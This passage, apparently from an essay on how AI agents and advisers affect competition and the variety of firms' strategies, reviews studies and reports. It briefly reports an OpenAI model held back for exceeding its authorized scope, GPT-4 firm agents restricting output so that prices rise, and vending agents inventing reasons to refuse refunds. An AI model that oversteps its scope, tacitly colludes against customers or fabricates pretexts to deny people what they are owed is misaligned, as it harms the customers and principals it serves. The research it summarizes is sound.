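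In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. OpenAI's annualized revenue was reported at more than $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion on September 29. Both figures predate the planned release, so neither measures what the delay cost.

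The decision may not have reduced OpenAI's expected profit. A business that gives an AI agent access to its computers wants the agent to stay within its instructions, and may sue if it doesn't, so a company that cared only about profit might also have held the model back. An outsider who wanted to know whether OpenAI was keeping a side constraint would need to know whether it would have held the model back even if it had expected the release to be profitable after lawsuits and lost customers.

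### When rivals accept the same limit

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

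A company can probably afford evaluators on its own, but a slowdown, like Roe's industry-wide tax, is easier to bear if rivals bear it too. The earlier example of two firms shows how much easier. They make the same product at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. The table compares two limits: safety tests that cost 5 per unit sold, and a cap of 30 units a year. A firm without a cap chooses its most profitable output.

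| | Price | Profit of X | Profit of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Only X pays for tests | 41.7 | 1,344 | 1,736 |
| Both pay for tests | 43.3 | 1,469 | 1,469 |
| Only X caps its output | 45 | 1,350 | 2,025 |
| Both cap their output | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

If firm X alone pays for tests, its profit falls by 256, partly because Y takes some of its customers. If both firms pay, X's profit falls by only 131, because the price rises and Y has no cost advantage. If each firm had to earn 1,400 to satisfy its investors, X could not survive paying for the tests alone, but both firms would survive if both paid.

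The cap has an even stronger effect in the same direction. When X caps its output alone, it makes 10 fewer units and Y makes 5 more, which offsets half of the cut. When both accept the cap, each earns 200 more than with no limits. Their customers pay for this, since the price rises from 40 to 60. An agreement to slow down could therefore have the same effects as a cartel, whatever its members intended. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, so AI companies that want to coordinate their pace may need a government's permission. Regulators would have reason to ask whether a particular delay reduces a danger or only raises prices.

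Such an agreement would also be hard to maintain. If X keeps to the cap, Y can raise its profit from 1,800 to 2,025 by breaking it. A similar temptation ended the Bay Street Triumvirate. Outside evaluators could help if they let each company check that the others were complying. Companies that never joined would be a harder problem, particularly those in other countries, and Amodei's proposal for international cooperation is partly meant to bring them in.

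## Whether better optimization leads firms to the same strategy

Firms can adopt the same strategy without coordinating. If they all seek the most profitable plan and there is only one, firms that search well should find it, while firms that search badly may settle on different, less profitable plans. AI that searches better than managers could therefore remove variety that existed only because managers searched badly. Whether this happens depends on how a firm's decisions interact and how a plan's return changes once rivals copy it.

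### Peaks and poor search

Suppose a bakery must decide which bread to bake, how to bake it and where to sell it. Each decision has two options, which gives eight strategies. The last column shows what the bakery earns if it starts with a given strategy and keeps making the single change that raises its return most, until no single change raises it.

| Bread | Baking | Sales | Return at the start | Return when the search stops |
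|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Automated | Supermarkets | 11 | 11 |
| White | Automated | Own shop | 8 | 11 |
| White | By hand | Supermarkets | 4 | 11 |
| Sourdough | Automated | Supermarkets | 7 | 11 |
| White | By hand | Own shop | 5 | 13 |
| Sourdough | Automated | Own shop | 9 | 13 |
| Sourdough | By hand | Supermarkets | 6 | 13 |
| Sourdough | By hand | Own shop | 13 | 13 |

The decisions interact. Baking by hand instead of on a line adds 4 to the return on sourdough sold in the bakery's own shop, but subtracts 7 from the return on white bread sold in supermarkets. Two of the strategies are therefore local peaks, meaning that no single change improves them. A bakery earning 11 can't improve by changing two decisions either, and has to change all three at once to reach 13.

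Economists and biologists call such a set of returns a rugged landscape, with height representing success. Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, used one to explain why organizations differ. In his model, an organization's form at founding has a lasting effect because it influences which peak the organization finds. Selection then changes how common each form is. Organizations with highly interdependent decisions often failed when conditions changed, though a successful reorientation greatly improved their chances. Those with more independent decisions could adapt in small steps.

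The number of peaks depends on how much the decisions interact. With N decisions and two options for each, there are 2^N strategies, and each has N neighbors that differ from it in one decision. If no decision affects the value of another, there is only one peak, because the firm can get each decision right separately. At the other extreme, every decision affects the value of all the others, so changing one gives a return unrelated to the old one. A strategy is then a peak if it happens to be the best of N + 1 strategies, itself and its neighbors. The chance of that is 1/(N + 1), so the average number of peaks is

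2^N / (N + 1)

For three decisions this gives 2, as in the bakery example, and for ten it gives about 93.

By the same reasoning, fewer strategies survive a stronger search. If a firm can also test changes to two decisions at once, each strategy has to beat more alternatives. The table assumes ten decisions that all interact.

| Most decisions the firm can change at once | Alternatives it compares | Average number of strategies where it could stop |
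|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 93 |
| 2 | 55 | 18 |
| 3 | 175 | 6 |
| 4 | 385 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 |

Firms that test one change at a time may settle on dozens of different strategies, each of which no single change would improve. Firms that can compare every strategy all choose the one with the highest return. An AI system that could reliably predict the results of changing four decisions together would remove most of this variety without changing any strategy's return.

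In a real firm, each decision usually affects only some of the others, so real landscapes probably have fewer peaks than this, and poor search preserves less variety. Firms also don't all face the same landscape. A bakery in a village without a supermarket might search perfectly and still reach a different strategy from one in a city. And a firm that learns of a higher peak doesn't have to move there. If investors require a return of 8, a baker who likes making white bread can stay with a strategy that returns 11 after an AI system has told her about one that returns 13, unless the bakeries that do move push her return below 8.

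### When copying lowers the return

In the table, a bakery's return does not depend on how many others choose the same strategy. A later conference paper, *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes: Competitive Strategies in the Presence of a Common Objective*, drops this assumption. It distinguishes how good an organizational form is in itself from what an organization gains by using it when rivals compete for the same market.

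Suppose the return to a strategy falls by 1 for each additional bakery that uses it. If six bakeries searched perfectly, four would make sourdough by hand and two would make automated white bread for supermarkets, and each would earn 10. A bakery that changed to any other strategy would earn 9 at most. If all six made sourdough, each would earn only 8, and the first to switch to white bread would earn 11. As on the street of bakeries and cafés described earlier, good optimizers spread out because crowding lowers their returns.

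Crowding can also help firms that search badly. If only one bakery sold white bread to supermarkets, no single change would raise its return. But if all six bakeries had started with that strategy, each would earn only 6, and one of them could raise its return to 8 by opening its own shop. Switching to sourdough would then raise it to 9, and baking by hand would raise it to 13.

How much firms' strategies differ depends on how much copying a strategy lowers its return. If each extra bakery making sourdough lowered the return by only 0.2, all six could make it and earn 12, and none would want to switch. In this example, they all choose the same strategy unless each additional bakery lowers the return by more than 0.4. An AI system that finds the best plan for every firm therefore leads them to the same strategy when it has plenty of customers, and to different strategies when customers are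 scarce.

### Learning firms that split three ways

An early simulation produced this kind of spreading among firms that learned their own strategies. In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024) built an artificial economy with 1,000 workers, a bank, 20 makers of machinery and 100 makers of consumer goods. Most of the consumer-goods firms followed a fixed rule that moved their prices toward the market average and their output toward demand. Up to 20 instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to repeat the actions that have earned the most reward. The reward was profit, with a heavy penalty for bankruptcy. In each period, a learning firm compared its price with the average and its output with demand, then adjusted its price and output.

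The learners discovered three strategies:

- Market power: make very little and charge far more than the average. This paid when customers compared only two firms before buying.
- Dumping: charge slightly less than the fixed-rule firms and sell a great deal. This paid when customers compared more firms and there were few other learners.
- What Brusatin and colleagues loosely call perfect competition: make a moderate amount and charge the market price. This was the safe choice when many learners were competing hard.

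They then varied the number of learners while customers compared five firms. When the learners pooled their experience in a single table, one or two used dumping, but three or more all settled on the market price, and their profits fell sharply. When each learner kept its own table, three could all keep dumping. With four, they began to divide between dumping and the market price, and with 20 they followed all three strategies. On average, learners with separate tables also earned more than those sharing one.

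Good optimization did not make the 20 firms alike, even though they had the same aim, method and options. The ones that shared a table could not split up because they could only follow one policy. But 80 of the 100 firms still used the fixed rule, and dumping worked partly by taking customers from them, so the split might have looked quite different if every firm had been learning. The three strategies were also only different combinations of price and quantity for the same goods, so they were not very far apart by the measures used earlier for real industries.

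### One language model in five firms

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) tested whether language models would behave alike in a market where firms choose how much to make and their total output sets the price. Each firm could also invest up to a fifth of its initial profit in lowering its production costs. The agents used GPT-4, released in 2023. They received their own past decisions and results, the market price and total output, but not the underlying formulas or their rivals' identities.

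In one market, five firms started with shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. Deshpande and Jacobson compared the firms' choices with the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no firm can earn more by changing only its own decisions. In three runs of 300 periods each, all five firms invested close to the equilibrium amount, but the four largest produced less than the equilibrium quantity and the smallest produced more. Prices averaged between 12% and 32% above the equilibrium level.

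A firm's best level of investment depends less on its rivals than its best level of output does. Investing the maximum was the most profitable choice in 99.8% of the cases that Deshpande and Jacobson checked, whatever the other firms were doing, so agents that optimize well should all choose it. The best output depends on a firm's size and on how much its rivals produce. Better optimization may therefore lead firms to cut costs in similar ways while they still compete for customers differently.

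The difference in output is weaker evidence of variety than it looks, because the researchers set the firms' sizes and costs. When two identical firms competed, both usually limited their output. Across nine runs, some firms made only half of the equilibrium quantity, and prices at times doubled. Customers in this market spend the same total amount at any price, so limiting output is very profitable. If both firms halve their output, the price doubles, their revenue stays the same, and their production costs fall by half. By Deshpande and Jacobson's formulas, each firm's profit rises from 20 to 32.5.

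Deshpande and Jacobson consider this deliberate collusion without any agreement. They note that GPT-4 found the equilibrium when its rival was a simple program, and that two firms that always chose their best reply to each other would have returned to it in about three steps. The second test shows that a different method would have found the equilibrium, but not why GPT-4 stayed away from it. A rival that is also learning is harder to predict than a program with a fixed rule.

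They also suggest that the smallest firm understood its position and exploited the others' restraint, since its profit more than doubled. But it began with a margin of only 5% of the price, so a 12% price rise would more than triple that margin even if the firm did nothing. The agents did respond to their rivals, though. When programs that always made the best reply replaced the two largest firms, the price fell almost to its equilibrium level and the other firms' output moved closer to its own equilibrium level.

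### Agents that stop exploring

These agents chose only prices, quantities and investment. Neshenko and Ryall (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, asked what would happen if every firm in an industry made its whole strategy a delegated choice, with an AI agent selecting the business model. They answered with a mathematical model, in which each agent repeats three steps:

1. It updates its forecasts using the results of its last choice.
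2. It forecasts the profit from every business model in its catalog over a fixed number of periods.
3. It picks the one with the highest forecast, and the firm carries it out.

The catalog is finite but may contain trillions of business models, including many that nobody has tried. Each agent also has the advantages of learning from evidence exactly according to probability theory, facing a market whose underlying behavior never changes, and starting with a list of theories that includes the correct one. The agents' main handicap is that they see results only for the business models they use.

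Neshenko and Ryall studied three regimes. In the first, an agent's records have a category for everything that could happen. In the second, something unforeseen can happen, and the agent adds a category for it. In the third, a human manager can add a business model that was missing from the catalog. In every regime, once any discoveries have stopped, the industry gets arbitrarily close to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent's forecasts fit what it observes but options it never tries stay misjudged. For any margin of error, however small, an agent's forecast probabilities for what will happen to its firm eventually all stay within that margin of the true ones.

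Neshenko and Ryall's example has two firms with a production cost of 10 a unit and a price of 100 minus total output. Each agent can choose among three outputs. The table shows what an agent expects to earn from each output at the start, and what it would actually earn if its rival made 22.5 units. The table leaves out some random errors that Neshenko and Ryall add to the observed price.

| Output | Profit the agent expects | Actual profit |
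|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 837 | 1,013 |
| 30 | 778 | 1,125 |
| 45 | 534 | 1,013 |

Both agents start with 22.5 units, do better than they expected, and become surer of their choice. Neither tries 30, so neither learns that it would earn more by switching alone. This mistake benefits both, because each would earn only 900 if both switched. The firms earn as much as a cartel would, although neither agent has threatened the other or even recognized that producing less raises the price.

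One trial of 30 units would have exposed the mistake. Brusatin and colleagues' learners acted at random at least 1% of the time during training, which gave them a chance to notice such errors. Neshenko and Ryall's agents try something new only when their forecasts justify it. An owner who made her agent experiment regularly might therefore avoid lock-in, at least until her rival did the same. The lock-in also depends on the market never changing. If customers' tastes or the price of materials shifted, the forecasts would become less accurate and the agents would have reason to reconsider.

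The result concerns how each firm's strategy changes over time, and it doesn't imply that firms become alike. The two agents in the example match because they began with the same forecasts. With different forecasts, they might have settled permanently on different outputs, as Levinthal's organizations ended up on different peaks because of where they started. Neshenko and Ryall think that every firm might find a profitable niche and stay there. Such a firm could even keep launching new products if its business model called for constant research.

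### Why a manager might leave things alone

In the third regime, a manager can break the lock-in by adding a new business model, which makes the agents start learning again. According to Neshenko and Ryall, it pays her to try only if

ηδᵈ(2ω − 1)s/(1 − δ) > K + φ + η(1 − δᵈ)V

Here η is the chance that she finds a better business model, s is the amount it would save each year, and δ is what a dollar due next year is worth today. d is the number of years the agents need to settle down again, and ω is the chance that the industry then returns to its comfortable profits instead of falling into a price war. K is the cost of the search, φ is the expected loss from rivals' retaliation and other disruption, and V is the value of leaving things as they are.

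Suppose that η is one half, s is 2, δ is 0.95, ω is 0.8, and K and φ add up to 3.

| Current yearly profit | Years to settle down | Expected gain | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10.3 | 17.3 | Leave things alone |
| 4 | 3 | 10.3 | 8.7 | Add the new model |
| 10 | 1 | 11.4 | 8.0 | Add the new model |

A more profitable firm loses more while the agents relearn, so very profitable firms have the least reason to try anything new. Firms whose investors accept lower returns have more reason to try, because savings that arrive years later are worth more to them.

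The decision depends on two questionable assumptions, one that favors leaving things alone and one that favors going ahead. First, the formula assumes that after a successful search the firm earns nothing until the agents settle down. If it still earned half its usual profit, the cost in the first row would fall to 10.1 and the manager would go ahead. Second, the formula treats the harm from a price war as no larger than the hoped-for savings, although Neshenko and Ryall describe profits as falling almost to zero. If profits disappeared, she would leave things alone in all three cases.

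### Whether only people can add a business model

People matter in this model because it assumes that only they can add to the catalog. Neshenko and Ryall assume this partly because companies currently decide which options their AI systems may propose and which results they record. They also argue that current AI cannot notice that its options are incomplete and then look for what is missing, pointing to weaknesses in learning from a few examples, handling unfamiliar problems, reasoning about causes and setting goals. They acknowledge that colleagues have disputed the model's assumption about people more than any other, and that people's advantage may be temporary.

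Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite a 2023 finding that AI systems did much worse than people on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles designed to be unlike anything in a model's training. Later systems, such as OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, scored far higher on the original version of the test. The puzzle results therefore no longer support the claim that AI systems can't invent a business, though they don't prove that the systems can.

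The model also treats two kinds of discovery differently without much reason. An agent adds unforeseen events to its records without human help, but it cannot add a business model that it sees a competitor using successfully. A company could easily let the agent do this, and could also let it talk to customers or search for new suppliers, as the vending agents in Soltes and Jung's experiment did when they looked online for wholesalers.

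Neshenko and Ryall could answer that any business model an agent can put together was already in its catalog, because they define the catalog that way. New business models must then come from outside by definition. Neshenko and Ryall concede in a note that people don't need superior minds to know things an agent doesn't. New information restarts the search, and it could come from a customer's complaint, a new law or another company's AI system as well as from a human manager.

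If AI agents could expand their own catalogs, they might still choose not to. An agent told to maximize the firm's value would weigh the same gains and costs as the manager, so a very profitable firm would keep its current strategy. A newcomer has no profits to protect, so V is zero for it and the last term of the formula disappears. Neshenko and Ryall expect new strategies to come increasingly from newcomers. If so, the variety in an industry run by AI agents would depend a good deal on how easily new firms could start.

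### A market of arithmetic agents

Selection can also reduce the variety in a population whose members do not optimize at all. In an experiment Pilgrim and colleagues reported in October 2026, twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same arithmetic question in each round, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent began with a balance of 1,000 and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

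In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agents paid 1 for each token of output, a token being a word or part of one. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. Its replacement got a copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, which the language model itself had rewritten. Neither the model nor the agents had information about how the market paid. For comparison, a third condition had no money, and two agents chosen at random left in each round. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

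| | Wrong answers cost money | Tokens cost money | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Accuracy in the last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per agent in the last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founding lineages left, of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The two markets had different survival criteria. An agent broke even at 80% accuracy in the first and at 100 tokens per answer in the second. Surviving prompts in the first market instructed agents to work step by step and check their calculations. In the second, they instructed agents to answer at once without reasoning, and one began with "You are a silent calculator". Agents that skipped reasoning saved tokens but usually got the answer wrong.

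A founding lineage is all the agents whose prompts descend from the same original prompt. When agents left at random, the number of lineages fell from 20 to 6.7. In the market that charged for tokens, about as many agents left per round but only 1.3 lineages remained, so selection explains most of the difference between 6.7 and 1.3. In the market that rewarded accuracy, 5.1 lineages remained. Fewer than one agent left per round there, so chance alone would probably have left more than 6.7 lineages. Selection therefore removed more lineages from that market than the difference between 6.7 and 5.1 suggests.

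The difference between 5.1 and 1.3 surviving lineages may partly reflect how soon the agents met the survival criterion. At 94% accuracy the average agent earned 70 a round, so few still went bankrupt. At 160 tokens the average agent was still losing 60 a round when the experiment ended, so bankruptcies continued and one lineage of prompts took over. Counting lineages also measures descent rather than strategy. The five that survived where accuracy was rewarded had different ancestors but mostly gave careful, accurate answers.

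Some of the rise in accuracy may have come from the rewriting. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% even without selection, perhaps because the model tended to make prompts more elaborate, though with only ten runs this could have been chance. The gap between that 67% and the 94% reached with selection is better evidence that the market favored accuracy.

Like a firm's routines, a successful system prompt passes to later agents in recognizable form. Winter had argued that selection needs this kind of inheritance. The experiment shows that copying and bankruptcy are enough to make the members of a population more alike, even if none of them is trying to win. The same starting prompts led to opposite ways of working when customers paid for different things.

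The experiment is much weaker evidence about how many strategies an industry can sustain. Every agent faced the same question, with one right answer, and a correct answer paid the same however many others gave it. No agent could gain by serving different customers or avoiding a crowded strategy, so the force that separated the bakeries was missing. The customers who charged for tokens also kept paying for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten, which few real customers would do once they had checked. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that prices both accuracy and tokens. A test closer to real firms would include some customers who want careful answers and others who want quick ones, and would pay agents less as more of them served the same group. Careful and quick agents might then both survive.

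## Whether firms that use the same AI advisers choose alike

Bankruptcy made the arithmetic agents more alike, but firms can also become alike without market pressure. If their managers all ask the same language model what to do, they may all get the same answer. Such firms may have other good strategies that they never considered, unlike a firm that can't safely leave its strategy because no other would work.

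In the earlier example of six bakeries, each type of bread earned less as more bakeries made it, so the bakeries did best when some made sourdough and others made white bread. If all six followed the same model's advice to make sourdough, the first to switch back to white bread would earn more, so market pressure would not explain why they all kept making sourdough.

Someone who knew only that six bakeries made sourdough couldn't tell whether the market or the advice was responsible, but the two causes have different consequences.

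| Event | If the market made the firms alike | If a shared adviser did |
|---|---|---|
| One firm tries something different | It earns less | It may earn as much or more |
| Some firms change advisers | They keep the same strategy | They may choose another one |
| A different strategy becomes the most profitable | Firms change too, or close | Firms carry on until the advice changes |

Managers copy successful firms, as Alchian pointed out, and consultants were selling the same plan to several clients long before AI. A language model could spread a convention faster, and to firms that have never heard of each other.

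### Strategic advice that follows fashion

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested seven leading models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They made each model choose between two options in seven common dilemmas, and repeated each question 50 times:

- explore new markets, or get more out of the existing business
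- centralize authority, or spread it through the company
- aim for short-term results, or for long-term ones
- compete with other firms, or collaborate with them
- innovate radically, or in small steps
- differentiate, by selling something distinctive at a higher price, or commoditize, by selling a standard product cheaply
- automate jobs, or augment workers by giving them better tools.

In most of these dilemmas, the models' average answers clustered tightly on one side. Nearly all the models favored differentiation, augmentation and the long term. They clearly disagreed only on exploring new markets.

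The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials with ChatGPT to see whether better prompts would change its answers. They reworded the questions, asked for pros and cons, and promised a reward. None of this reduced the preference for differentiation or augmentation by as much as 2%. In the other five dilemmas, changing the prompt shifted the answers by 22% on average, mostly because of the order of the options. Swapping that order made the model 19% less likely to choose the option it had favored.

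Another 15,000 or more trials included a description of the company, which might be a technology start-up, a bank, a hospital or a nonprofit. On average, adding the description shifted the share of favored answers by only 11% from the baseline, sometimes up and sometimes down.

Romasanta and colleagues blame the models' training text. Business writers praise differentiation and collaboration far more often than cheap standard products, and the models reproduce that preference. McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, similarly traces both the strengths and weaknesses of language models to their sensitivity to how often something appears in their training data.

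If this explanation is right, the models agree because they learned from similar writing, and their agreement isn't evidence that one strategy is the most profitable. The researchers didn't calculate what either option would earn. The order in which a manager lists two options also affected the advice, though it can't affect a firm's profit. Walmart grew very large by keeping its costs low, a strategy close to the one the models usually advised against.

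The experiment treats an even split between the options as neutral. But if long-term investment usually pays better, a good adviser will usually recommend it, so the results don't show that the advice is bad. The small effect of context is better evidence of a problem, because a bank and a start-up probably shouldn't get nearly the same answers. Managers may also ask for advice differently than the researchers did. When the researchers let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended both options at once, which they think leads firms to do neither well.

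Advice to differentiate also leaves firms many options. Ten shoemakers who followed it could each choose a different specialty, such as hiking boots or wedding shoes, and become less alike. But if they all asked a model how to differentiate and got the same idea, they would become more alike.

### Similar ideas from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar such ideas are. They put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. To compare two answers, they converted each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

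similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a and b are the two embeddings. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the answers have nothing to do with each other. For the 25 models that the paper describes in detail, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

Some of the requests were ones a business might make, such as a short description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in different countries, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in their descriptions and had several other phrases in common. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

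Two people who described the same phone case would also use many of the same words, so part of the similarity comes from the request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) estimated how large that part might be by comparing answers to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas. They found that 20% to 32% of these pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study by Jiang and colleagues exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. But that study included no answers from people for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the effect is real.

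*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study in which Wenger and Kenett found that language models' answers to standard creativity tests were substantially more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured.

Models can produce other ideas when people ask for them. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models write metaphors about time. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, but a few compared it to a glacier, a candle or a calligrapher. The answers reliably became more varied when the researchers changed the prompt.

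In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave five models 81 design problems, 26 of them about strategies, and tried 25 prompts on each. Short prompts that asked for wild or unconventional ideas worked better than many elaborate ones based on professional creativity methods. The ideas became more novel than those the models produced from plain prompts, but different models still proposed similar solutions, most of them involving digital technology. Ten firms that each asked for something wild might therefore get ideas that were new to their industry but similar to one another. This study also had no human answers for comparison.

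If firms do act on similar ideas, customers may lose more than the firms do. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), from Columbia Business School, argues that fewer successful innovations emerge when firms pursue the same ideas. Suppose ten firms each launch a product that has a one-in-ten chance of success. If the products are different and succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten firms launch the same product, that probability is 10%.

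Firms have a reason to avoid choosing the same product. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of success and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If ten firms launch it and share the market equally, each expects to earn 1. A firm that alone launched a different product with the same value and chance of success would expect to earn 10. But to see this advantage, the firm would have to know or guess that its rivals had received the same idea.

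### Choices people keep and choices they delegate

People may also reject or change a model's suggestions before they act on them. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, looked for convergence in finished work. He studied 61,565 programs that people submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where contestants compete to solve the same data problem.

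The clearest change was in the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. One seed usually works about as well as another, but many programmers use 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. About 42% of the submissions that set a seed used this number when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and 92% did by May 2026.

To compare whole programs, Burtch used two measures. One compares their wording, such as the names that programmers give to variables. The other uses embeddings designed for computer code, which place two programs close together if they do similar things, even in different words. He tested both on artificial programs and found that they separated wording from approach as he intended. For each measure, he then estimated

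y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂P + β₃(t × P) + ε

where t is the number of months since ChatGPT's release and P is 1 after the release and 0 before it. The earlier trend is β₁, and β₃ is the change in that trend. Distance is the average difference between two submissions to the same contest. Spread is roughly the number of independent ways in which a contest's submissions vary.

| | Monthly trend before | Change in monthly trend | 95% confidence interval for the change |
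|---|---|---|---|
| Share using 42, in percentage points | 0.315 | +0.918 | 0.819 to 1.017 |
| Distance in wording | 0.0000 | −0.0017 | −0.0029 to −0.0005 |
| Distance in approach | +0.0005 | −0.0007 | −0.0021 to +0.0006 |
| Spread in wording | +0.050 | −0.160 | −0.239 to −0.081 |
| Spread in approach | −0.004 | +0.044 | −0.019 to +0.106 |

The wording of submissions became more alike, and by mid-2026 the change in trend had reduced the distance between them by about 9%. Neither measure of approach changed significantly. Contestants who had competed before ChatGPT's release showed the same pattern, so newcomers who relied heavily on AI don't explain it.

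The evidence that approaches did not converge is stronger for spread than for distance. The confidence interval for distance includes −0.0017, so approaches could have converged as fast as wording without the study detecting it. The interval for spread leaves much less room for that. Burtch also estimated how much contestants had used AI, by training a program to recognize AI-written comments in their code. Where the share of AI-assisted work was 10 percentage points higher, the distance in wording was 0.017 smaller and the distance in approach was 0.009 smaller. Even the second difference would seldom arise by chance. The link doesn't prove that AI caused the convergence, because easy contests may attract both AI users and similar solutions, but it is a reason to treat the absence of a trend as tentative.

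Burtch explains the results by what people specify when they ask an AI system for help. A contestant may tell it which learning algorithm to use but not which random seed to set or how to load the data. On his account, the choices people make themselves stay diverse, while those they leave to the model converge on its defaults. Consistent with this, he found the largest effects in variable names and in the code for loading, handling and plotting data, and none in the choice of machine-learning functions.

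The same contestant might make a choice one day and leave it to the model the next. Someone who only wants a bug fixed may not care how the model does it, and someone who thinks the model knows better may let it choose the whole approach. If managers came to trust AI advice on strategy that much, their strategies could converge as random seeds did.

Kaggle also rewards originality more than many workplaces do, because contestants see a public ranking and gain from finding something others have missed. Burtch thinks approaches may converge more in routine programming, where nobody gains much from an unusual solution. His sample includes only people who chose to publish their code, and contestants don't have to find customers or pay staff. A firm may have more reason than a contestant to be different if imitation lowers its profits, or less if its customers all want the same thing.

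Similar work can create a shared risk even when each piece looks good. Kaggle ranks submissions first on data that contestants can test against repeatedly, then on data they haven't seen. Scores fell further between the two rankings in contests with more similar submissions. Contestants who made the same choices may have made the same mistakes, like the firms in Kuhle's model that all chose the method that usually worked.

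### Passing an owner's trade-offs to an AI manager

Owners who let AI make decisions might still keep the most important choice by telling it what they value. Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, tested how well this works with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. In each of 1,000 invented situations, the model chose from two to five options for wages, for prices and output, or for community spending. The prompt stated exactly how much shareholders, employees, customers and society would gain or lose under each option.

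From the model's choices, Foster and Rawski estimated the weight it gave to each group, using the formula

U = (Σ θᵢWᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Wᵢ is the benefit to group i, θᵢ is that group's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The number ρ measures how easily a gain to one group makes up for a loss to another. When ρ is 1, U is the weighted average of the benefits.

In the first of three experiments, the model received no information about the firm. In the second, the prompt described the firm's industry, type and objective. In the third, copies of the model were trained on 10,000 decisions each, so that each copy would learn a particular set of weights.

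| | Shareholders | Employees | Customers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Prompt: firm maximizes profit | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Trained to maximize profit | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Intended weights | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Prompt: firm is a nonprofit | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Trained for a nonprofit | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
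| Intended weights | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If ρ is 1, the unguided model would give up $1 of profit whenever employees gained more than 89 cents, so it would approve an ordinary raise, which gives employees $1 for every $1 it takes from the owners. The model would require employees to gain at least $1.38 after a prompt about maximizing profit, and at least $2.72 after training. An owner who cared only about profit would refuse no matter how much employees gained.

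A profit-seeking owner and the head of a nonprofit should differ by 1.00 in the weight they give to shareholders. Their AI managers differed by 0.27 with prompts alone and by 0.59 with training. Both methods moved the model in the right direction, but organizations with opposite aims would still have acted more alike than they intended. Nobody at the profit-seeking firm had chosen its manager's generosity to employees, and under strong competition the firm might also be unable to afford it.

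The weight on employees seems to be left over from the model's original preferences. Random mistakes would probably have left some weight on customers and society too, but those weights fell almost to zero. Training might work better with more examples or a larger model. The vending machine agents described earlier began inventing reasons to refuse refunds after being told only to maximize profit, so some newer models may follow a simple aim much more closely than Llama did.

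Most owners have more complicated aims than that, and may not be able to state them as weights. Foster thinks people too readily assume that a model will base its decision on what they tell it, according to Ivey Business School (2026), where he works. Owners also rarely have exact figures for how a decision will affect each group. An owner who wants to treat her workers well may not know how much profit she would give up for them until she has to decide.

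An organization can instead show a model how it has decided in the past. *Whose Alignment?* tested whether models would follow an organization's way of weighing the facts. In fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, spelling out the court's past policy helped the models that had matched it poorly. In consumer lending, similar guidance had inconsistent effects. Neither a model's price nor its scores on general tests predicted how well it matched an organization before any guidance, so an owner can't buy the most capable model and assume it will decide as she would.

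### Who chooses when managers specify less

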